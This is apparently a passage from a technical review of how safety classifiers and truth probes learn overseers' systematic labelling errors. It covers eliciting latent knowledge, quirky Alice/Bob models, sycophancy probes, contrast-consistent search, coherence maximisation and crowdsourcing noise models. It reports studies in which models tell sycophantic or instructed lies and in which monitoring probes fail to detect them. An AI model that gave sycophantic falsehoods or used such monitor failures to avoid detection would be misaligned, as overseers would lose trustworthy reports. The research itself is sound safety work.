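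Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the errors. An AI critic could point out how a person might be mistaken, and developers could recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing cases. They estimate that if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. Safety data have far more errors than this. Wu and Wei's check flagged about 5% of their pairs, and even if only half of those flags were right, the error rate would be hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000. A higher error rate can be harmless, as it is with C, but a developer would need to know which messages the errors affect.

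If they had to act at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train several different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them flagged it. When a reporter raises an alarm that no person would have raised, they expect it to be right, because a reporter simulating a person would have raised no alarm. This reasoning fails if training rewards false alarms, as B's labels do by marking most crude benign messages as harmful.

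The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a more direct defence that penalises a reporter if its activations help another model predict what people will believe. But people are often right, so an honest reporter's activations would help too. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements from overseers of varying quality, with the quality stated, and then asking it for an ideal overseer's judgement. No real label comes from an ideal overseer, so the method depends on the model generalising correctly from real overseers to an ideal one.

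### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

To find out what a probe learns when a model represents both a truth and a mistake, researchers need to know what each of them is. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which they did. They took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. When the prompt contained the name Alice, they trained the model to answer correctly. When it contained the name Bob, they trained it to follow a false rule that a person might plausibly use. Four of the rules were:

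| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence contradict the second? | Yes, if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if it is the true sum with the first digit raised by one |

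Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the correct answers, using activations from Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's prompts. The probes mostly still gave the correct answers, although the models gave Bob's. The best method was a logistic regression that used the activations for both possible answers to a question. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and one trained on correct answers in Alice's.

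Probes on early layers recovered little information about the answer. Those on middle layers usually gave the true answer whichever name was in the prompt, while those on late layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer along with the model. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's performance on Alice's prompts was nearly as good as at the best layer. This resembles the proposal to read early stages of the computation, and it worked here. But the model had to produce Bob's answer at the end, so it is unsurprising that late layers represented that answer most strongly. The model's representation of an overseer's reaction to crude wording may not follow the same pattern.

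In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the numbers in arithmetic, how well known a city or book was, or how badly other language models did on the questions. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, and probes on more capable models did better. This is encouraging for training on easy cases, but the easy labels were all correct.

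A probe trained on correct labels can show that a model represents the truth, but not that a probe would find the truth if the labels were wrong. This is the main limit on what we can learn from these results about overseers' errors. Mallen and colleagues' reference measurements come closer to testing what a probe finds when the labels are wrong. The table gives average AUCs for telling true answers from false ones on hard questions.

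| Source of training activations | Training labels | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's prompts, last layer | Correct | Alice's prompts | 0.87 |
| Bob's prompts, last layer | Correct | Bob's prompts | 0.86 |
| Alice's easy prompts, earlier layer | Correct | Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Bob's prompts, last layer | Bob's | Bob's prompts | 0.53 |

The second and fourth rows use activations from the same layer and the same kind of prompt, but different labels. With correct labels, the probe did almost as well as on Alice's prompts, so the activations still encoded which answers were true. With Bob's labels, it did little better than chance on average. For questions about square numbers, its AUC was 0.26, so it usually ranked false answers above true ones.

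These activations are an unfavourable case, because Mallen and colleagues had trained the models to give Bob's answers in exactly these prompts. They also took a probe trained on Bob's labels and tested it on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The probe still tended to give Bob's answers. The middle layers therefore represented both answers whichever name was in the prompt, and the training labels determined which one the probe learned.

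Bob's name also makes the problem easier than it would be with real overseers, because in these models that one word marks every case in which the output is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues could detect Bob's hard questions without examples of his mistakes, by checking whether the probes' outputs across layers were unusual compared with their outputs on Alice's easy questions (an AUC of up to 0.95). A safety dataset has no such marker, and a developer may have no set of examples known to be free of the overseer's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues suggest studying models that learn from ordinary human feedback, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are reliable.

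### Probes trained on plausibility

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on the likelihood of text, which often accompanies truth. They used 10,000 texts that made no factual claims. Each text ended with the word or word fragment that a LLaMA model ranked either most likely or hundredth most likely. The probes learned to tell likely endings from unlikely ones, and Marks and Tegmark tested whether the probes could also tell true statements from false ones.

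The probes' accuracy depended on whether the true statements were also the likely ones. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to it was 0.95, and the probes were accurate. Adding "not" to these statements changed the correlation to −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model gives the highest probability to is France, which makes the statement false. On datasets like this, the probes did worse than chance. A developer who tested such a probe only on the original statements would have thought that it detected truth.

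The same models did represent truth. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing two numbers classified the Spanish translations correctly more than 95% of the time. But the plausibility probes could not have learned truth from their training texts, which were neither true nor false. The experiment therefore shows that the features distinguish truth from plausibility. It does not show that probes tend to learn plausibility rather than truth when both would fit the labels.

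In Marks and Tegmark's work on negation, a probe could track either truth or association. True statements that place a city in a country also pair the city with a country closely associated with it. When the statements are negated, the ones with the closely associated pair are false. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was reversed between the two kinds of sentence, as we would expect if those layers mainly recorded association. The directions lined up only in later layers. This supports the worry that a probe on early layers would pick up surface cues.

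Training on both kinds of sentence improved the probes, mainly on other negated statements. Association now predicted the right answer in only half of the training data, so it was no longer useful. The equivalent for overseer B would be to add polite harmful messages and crude benign ones with correct labels. Without these, a different type of linear probe would not help. Marks and Tegmark favour a difference-in-means probe, which uses the difference between the two classes' average activations, and this type generalised well from easy questions to hard ones in Mallen and colleagues' tests. But if we divide messages by B's labels, the two groups' averages differ by 0.8 in harm and 1.0 in wording. If the features record both properties equally strongly, the probe would still judge clashing messages by their wording.

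Marks and Tegmark concede that, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot tell whether a probe has learned what is true or what people commonly believe. A probe that had learned common belief (a human simulator) would have passed all their tests.

### Truth, sycophancy and inverted expectations

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models have one general representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, while other studies found that probes trained on one task failed on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings can be right, because a model can have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular domains.

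Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these five domains worked well on the others. They then tested two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, they counted true statements as the lies.

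The ordinary probes barely detected either kind of lie, with AUCs of about 0.55. The reverse test is more relevant to labelling errors. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on the lies with inverted expectations had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary domains, well below chance. Under the inverted labels, true statements count as lies, and the probe had apparently learned in part to classify them that way. The model represented truth well enough for other probes to detect it, with AUCs above 0.95 within each domain, but this did not stop the probe from fitting its labels.

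A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them, including both unusual kinds of lie. The features therefore contained a general direction that probes trained on narrower data had missed. When a probe fails on a new kind of message, the features may still contain the right answer. More varied training data can help the probe find it if the labels are correct, but it would not expose a mistake that the overseer makes in every domain.

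Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer to another domain from its similarity to a probe trained on that domain. Their similarity measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes' weights. A developer could use it to compare probes trained on two overseers' labels without any correct labels. If features recorded harm and wording equally strongly, probes trained on A's and B's labels would have a correlation of about 0.62. The developer could then tell that the overseers disagreed systematically, but not which of them was right.

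### Features after chat training

The failure on sycophancy was less severe in base models. In this comparison, Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the ordinary domains, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies:

| Model | AUC, base version | AUC, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar pattern. After chat training, the direction that separates sycophantic answers from sincere ones was less similar to the direction for ordinary truth. Even probes on the base models were not good detectors, so chat training explains only part of the failure.

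The raters whose judgements shape chat training sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to a correct one. The training may therefore have taught the models to distinguish agreeing with a user from stating a falsehood. If so, the raters' mistakes changed the features before any developer trained a probe on them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Ying and colleagues did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the rest of the chat training.

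Sycophancy may also be unusual in other ways. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression probes with probes based on the difference between class averages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour, and the difference between class averages was better at changing the model's output. For sycophancy, the results were reversed. They trace part of this reversal to their data, which is a reason not to attribute every peculiarity of sycophancy to chat training.

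How far a chat model's features are still self-supervised depends on what a probe has to detect. For harmful requests, Tsatsos's results suggest that text prediction supplies most of the useful information. When a classifier judges the model's own replies, the features are probably less independent of earlier overseers, because raters judged those replies. Freezing the features then preserves any effect that earlier overseers' labels had on them.

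In Burns and colleagues' experiments, further training made the correct answers easier to recover. Mallen and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. They made most of their models by training a small number of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best probes recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%.

The most worrying case is when a company uses the same raters, or the same AI judge, both to train its chat model and to label data for its safety probe. If the chat training made the overseer's mistakes more prominent in the features, the probe would learn them more easily. A developer could check for this by training probes with the same labels on the base and chat versions and comparing how many of the overseer's known mistakes each probe repeats. Switching to the base model's features, though, would require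 running a second large network on every message.

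## Finding a classifier without the overseer's labels

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the same activations and got either a probe for the truth or a probe for Bob's mistakes, depending on the training labels. A developer could avoid Bob's mistakes by not using his labels. The developer would then have to find the classifier using the structure of the features, for example by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The overseer's errors can't directly affect such a classifier, but something other than labels has to determine which of the model's many features it learns.

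### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe on yes-or-no questions without being told the correct answers. For a safety classifier, the question might be whether a message is harmful.

The method starts by writing each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). One of the two statements is true, but nobody records which. A language model processes both, and its activations are φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The most obvious difference between them is the final word, so the next step subtracts the average of each group:

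φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A probe p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b) then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5. For a new question, the probe's estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in this example.

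A probe that gets every answer backwards can be just as consistent and confident as one that gets every answer right, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the higher accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires true labels. In practice this is a small problem, because even a poor overseer can choose between the two options. Overseer B would agree with a perfect harm probe on 70% of messages and with its reversal on only 30%.

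On ten datasets with equally common answers, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a logistic regression trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS remained accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. In the one model that these prompts misled, direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

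A much simpler method did nearly as well. It takes the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), finds the direction along which they vary most (the first principal component), and classifies each question by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction. The method averaged 70.1% without using the consistency of truth.

### Planted features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, with h(q) equal to 1 or 0, and a probe with

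p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both parts of the loss are zero. If h is 1 for crude messages and 0 for polite ones, a probe that classifies harm by wording has the same loss as a perfect one.

The paired statements offer some protection. Both contain the same message, so a feature that records only wording has the same value in each and can't produce opposite probabilities. To classify messages by wording, the probe would need a feature for whether the answer fits the wording, such as "Yes" after a crude message. A language model that associates crude wording with harm probably has such a feature.

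The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by planting features in prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance. The principal-component method had learned to tell the two words apart, and so had many of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

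A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review ("Alice thinks it is positive"). The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt had introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which may have made her opinion unusually prominent. A smaller model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than an opinion.

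In a third test, Alice never stated an opinion on the text to be classified. The prompt gave examples in which Alice correctly classified texts by topic, except for those about companies, which Alice misclassified out of dislike for capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to the case of an overseer with a systematic bias, and its results were the most mixed.

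A logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the truth was still present in the activations, but the planted features were more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble even if they use more properties of truth, because a language model also benefits from representing what various groups of people believe, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. A probe that found one group's beliefs instead of the truth would be another human simulator.

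### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with a different criterion. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. A developer can then fine-tune the model on those labels. For a labelled dataset D, the score is

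U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the model assigns to label yᵢ when the prompt contains the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this second term, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant α is between 20 and 50.

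There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the label only with some probability, which shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

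The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources. The CCS column shows the accuracy of linear probes on the same tasks.

| Task | True labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
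| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

Alpaca is the most relevant of these tasks to safety. Each human training label came from one annotator, and each test label was the majority verdict of four. ICM's lead of 2.5 points suggests that it avoided some individual annotators' mistakes, but a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. There is clearer evidence that ICM can do better than its overseers in a task with recorded answers, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. People were right 60% of the time, and a model prompted with ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time.

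Wen and colleagues also found that models did better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. In most of the earlier experiments with language models, patterned errors did more damage than random ones, but those patterns came from outside the model. The model itself gave ICM's wrong labels a high probability, so it might have made many of the same mistakes without them.

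At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they would not reveal a bias that both Claude models share.

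Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much of this success was possible without ICM. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as new examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83% to 100%. These models could evidently do the tasks already and mainly needed to be shown the format.

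The result on TruthfulQA is also less impressive than it looks. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by their true labels, so one obvious answer could determine the labels of all the others. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without true labels would not know when to stop the process. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about ten points, while their own label-free methods improved less or not at all.

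ICM cannot find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's prior is already close to the process that generates the data.

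### Three challenges and two hopes

Benchmarks such as GSM8K are unusually favourable to these methods because correctness is the most prominent difference between the answers, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of these properties. It tests CCS, principal components and prompting with the model's own predictions on them. It also tests easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from correct labels on a simpler task, in this case judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

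To test the effect of prominent features, they gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a maths problem and asked which was correct. They then changed the prompt or one of the solutions in a way unrelated to correctness. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense.

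Two further datasets used features that occur naturally. One contained political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better. The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites and is closest to the work of a safety classifier. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. Naming the concept in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the methods find it.

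For imbalanced classes, the most realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training doesn't use these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers had an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. The results on maths were less consistent with theory. CCS worked as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but it worked less well when all were right.

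The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good classifier would give the opinions intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. That share would be close to 100% if all the opinions received the same intermediate score, and 50% if the method treated both kinds of text alike. No method reached 60%. In a post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that one prompting method ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

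Canavan and colleagues combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training by adding the CCS loss on the hard task to an ordinary loss on the easy one. They also used up to 256 principal components or random directions as probes and combined their weighted scores, in case one of the probes tracked the truth. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the others more than half the time. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUC of 0.9 there got about seven times the weight of one with 0.7.

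Weighted principal components avoided the confusion with political leaning but not the one between toxicity and sexual content, and no method did well on all three challenges. Normalising clusters of activations separately, a repair for prominent features proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), did not help appreciably when the prompt mentioned the professor's answer. The study did not include fine-tuning, so ICM in its original form might do better. But the study also used true labels to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes, which inflates their measured performance.

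### Harm without labels

To compare these methods with learning from an overseer, suppose again that a model's features record harm and wording, and that the two are independent. The principal-component method, which uses no labels, follows whichever feature varies more. A classifier trained on the overseer's labels is unaffected by how much each feature varies, provided it has plenty of data and no penalty on large weights. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts, assuming the unsupervised probe has the right sign.

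| Training labels | Harm more prominent | Wording more prominent |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 0% | 0% |
| B's | 50% | 50% |
| C's | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 50% |

Without the overseer's labels, the classifier depends on whichever feature the model represents most strongly. This helps if the overseer is like B and that feature is harm. If the feature is wording, the classifier makes the same mistakes that B's labels would have caused, and a harmless bias like C's becomes a harmful one.

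The table assumes that half of all messages are harmful, but harm is rare in real traffic, which makes the harm feature less prominent. If a share π of messages is harmful, the variance of the harm feature is 4π(1 − π) times what it would be in balanced data. At 1%, that is about 0.04. For the first principal component to follow harm, the model would have to represent harm about five times as strongly as wording, and at 0.1% about sixteen times as strongly. If the training messages contain no harm at all, the normalisation step removes the feature completely. A developer could add harmful messages until the classes are balanced, but would again need an overseer, whether a person or a model, to identify those messages.

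What counts as harmful is also partly a convention. A company's rules about which chemistry questions to answer may be as arbitrary to a pretrained model as a preference for poems about the sun. Labels can be consistent whichever group's rules they follow. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to generate examples that reflect the values of whichever group they specified, so the same model can supply coherent labels for conflicting sets of values. Wen and colleagues propose stating the rules in the prompt and having people check how the model interprets them. This could work well for clear rules, but the checkers can make systematic mistakes too.

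A pretrained model may know widely shared conventions well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to everyday moral judgements with four language models. On one benchmark, ICM's labels agreed with those of crowd workers at least 81% of the time. On another, with Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with the reference labels was 86% for common-sense morality but only 60% for judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant. Because the reference labels came from people, high agreement can't show whether ICM avoided mistakes that people commonly make.

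Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They tested whether models affirmed human rights for 213 groups of people, and the average error rate was 4.1% with ICM and 9.9% for chat models. But affirming the right seems to be the correct answer throughout this test, and ICM's score tends to be higher when every example gets the same label, so some of the improvement may come from that.

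The dialect bias that Törnberg found in nearly all the language models tested could persist even without an overseer, because a consistent prejudice in the pretraining text can be easier to predict than a subtle truth. Suppose ICM must choose between two sets of labels for 1,000 messages, one that follows harm and one that follows a cue such as dialect or crude wording. If the model can predict each label from the rest with probability 0.95 in the first set and 0.97 in the second, the sums of log probabilities are about −51 and −30. If neither set contains a contradiction, ICM chooses the second because its sum is higher.

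For this reason, the word "unsupervised" misdescribes where such a classifier's judgements come from. *Position* (2026), a paper about image models, asks researchers to disclose how the selection of pretraining data influences methods that use no labels. People wrote the text from which a language model learned what "harmful" means, and some of them had the same biases as the annotators whose labels the developer set aside. If an unsupervised probe and an overseer agree that a message is harmful, they may be making the same mistake. If they disagree, the developer needs a label from a more reliable source to find out which is wrong.

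## Modelling the overseers' confusions and buying clean labels

When an unsupervised probe and an overseer disagree, a developer can get cheap opinions from more overseers of the same kind or buy clean labels, which are correct but expensive. Several statistical methods use only the cheap opinions and try to work out which overseers to believe. They can succeed if the overseers make different mistakes.

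### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model gives each overseer a confusion matrix and assumes that, given a message's true class, each overseer's label is independent of the other overseers' labels and of everything else about the message.

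The true classes and the matrices are both unknown, but each is easy to estimate from the other. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, write zᵢⱼ for the label that overseer i gave message j. Let μᵢ(l, c) be the estimated probability that overseer i labels a message of class l as class c. The steps are:

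1. Estimate the true classes. The probability that message j belongs to class l is proportional to the product of μᵢ(l, zᵢⱼ) over all overseers.
2. Re-estimate the matrices. μᵢ(l, c) is the share of class-l messages that overseer i labelled c, with each message counted according to its probability of belonging to class l.

Suppose one overseer is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and only the first calls a message harmful. A majority vote would label the message benign. In the model, the first overseer's label multiplies the odds of harm by 9, and the other two divide them by 1.5 each. The message is therefore four times as likely to be harmful as benign.

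The algorithm can learn these accuracies without true labels because they determine how often the overseers agree. If overseer i is right on a share pᵢ of messages and aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, then overseers i and k agree on a share (1 + aᵢaₖ)/2 when their errors are independent. In the example, the first overseer agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. If the overseers are better than chance on average, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce these rates.

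EM can get stuck at a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Zhang and colleagues calculate a better starting point by dividing the overseers into three groups and measuring how the groups' labels vary together. They prove that even one round of EM from that starting point gives a result close to the best possible.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) compares Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting. If only √n of n overseers are experts and the rest guess, a majority vote among many overseers is wrong about 16% of the time. With even fewer experts, its error rate approaches 50%. Dawid and Skene's method can identify the experts and make almost no mistakes.

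But Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which majority voting is better. Suppose five raters know about cyberattacks and five know about biological weapons. Each is right 80% of the time in their own field and guesses in the other, and messages about biological weapons are rare. The algorithm estimates that the cyberattack experts are accurate and the other five are mostly guessing, so it relies on the cyberattack experts for everything. Its labels on biological weapons are then right only half the time, whereas a majority vote of all ten raters, with ties broken at random, is right 84% of the time.

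### Correcting the loss with a confusion matrix

A developer who knows an overseer's confusion matrix can also use it while training the classifier. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that when each overseer has a single accuracy, Dawid and Skene's model is equivalent to Angluin and Laird's model of random errors. When each overseer has a separate error rate for each class, Dawid and Skene's model matches the noise model that Natarajan and colleagues studied in 2013.

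Natarajan and colleagues changed the loss so that, averaged over the overseer's mistakes, it equals the loss on the true label. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if a message is harmful and ℓ₀ the loss if it is benign. As before, ρ₊ is the overseer's miss rate and ρ₋ the rate of false alarms. The corrected losses are

for the label "harmful": [(1 − ρ₋)·ℓ₁ − ρ₊·ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

for the label "benign": [(1 − ρ₊)·ℓ₀ − ρ₋·ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

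An earlier section described an overseer who misses 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, so that plain training never flags anything. For this overseer, the corrected loss is 2.71ℓ₁ − 1.71ℓ₀ for a message labelled harmful and 1.14ℓ₀ − 0.14ℓ₁ for one labelled benign. A truly harmful message gets the first loss 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time, which averages exactly ℓ₁. Training on enough labels can therefore find the right classifier. But the large multipliers amplify chance variation, so the method needs more labels as ρ₊ + ρ₋ approaches 1.

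Patrini and colleagues (2017) called this backward correction and compared it with forward correction, which converts the classifier's output instead. If the classifier gives a message a probability of harm p(x), the overseer should label it harmful with probability

ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·p(x),

and training compares this number with the label. With overseer A, the formula is 0.3 + 0.4p(x). Harmful messages, which A labels correctly 70% of the time, now get a score of 1 instead of 0.7. This solves the earlier problem with alarm thresholds above 0.7.

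Overseer B has the same confusion matrix as A, so B's labels get the same correction. The correction raises the score of crude benign messages from 0.55 to 0.625 and lowers the score of polite harmful messages from 0.45 to 0.375. No verdict changes, but the classifier becomes more confident in its mistakes.

### Learning the matrix and the classifier together

In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on images such as ultrasound scans and simultaneously learned each annotator's confusion matrix. The network estimates an image's true class, and each annotator's matrix converts this estimate into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual labels. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this uses the content of the examples, and it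 can work with only one label per image.

Many combinations of classifier and annotator errors predict the labels equally well, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which of the two is mistaken. Tanno and colleagues therefore penalise the trace of each annotator's confusion matrix (the sum of the probabilities of labelling each class correctly). Among combinations that fit the labels equally well, this favours the one with the least reliable annotators. They prove that the penalty recovers the true matrices if the model fits the labels exactly and, averaged over annotators, the correct label is more common than any particular mistake. The proof also assumes that annotators err independently and that their errors depend only on the image's class.

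With A's labels, the method correctly estimates A's accuracy at 70% and learns a perfect classifier. B breaks the assumption about content. B labels crude harmful messages as harmful 95% of the time and polite benign ones only 5% of the time, and no matrix with less than 95% accuracy can produce such extreme rates. With a small penalty, the method would therefore estimate B's accuracy at 95%, and its classifier would still label clashing messages by their wording.

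Some later models let the matrix vary with the input. If the matrices were known, this would be enough to recover the truth from B's labels. B labels crude messages "harmful" with probability 0.55 + 0.4η(x) and polite ones with probability 0.05 + 0.4η(x), where η(x) is the true probability of harm, so inverting these formulas gives η(x) for every message. But a developer cannot learn the two matrices from the labels, because B's labels also fit the alternative world in which crude messages are always harmful.

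Other models add a matrix for confusions that all annotators share. This can help when some annotators make the shared mistake less often than others. If all of them make it equally often, the model cannot separate the mistake from the correct label.

### Voting with shared mistakes

Adding overseers helps only if they don't all tend towards the same wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote among overseers of the same type, assuming they err independently on any given message. Overseer C has the milder bias and is right 85% of the time when a message's wording fits its content and 55% of the time when the two clash.

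| Overseers | Like A | Like B | Like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.3% | 78.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 65.3% | 84.7% |
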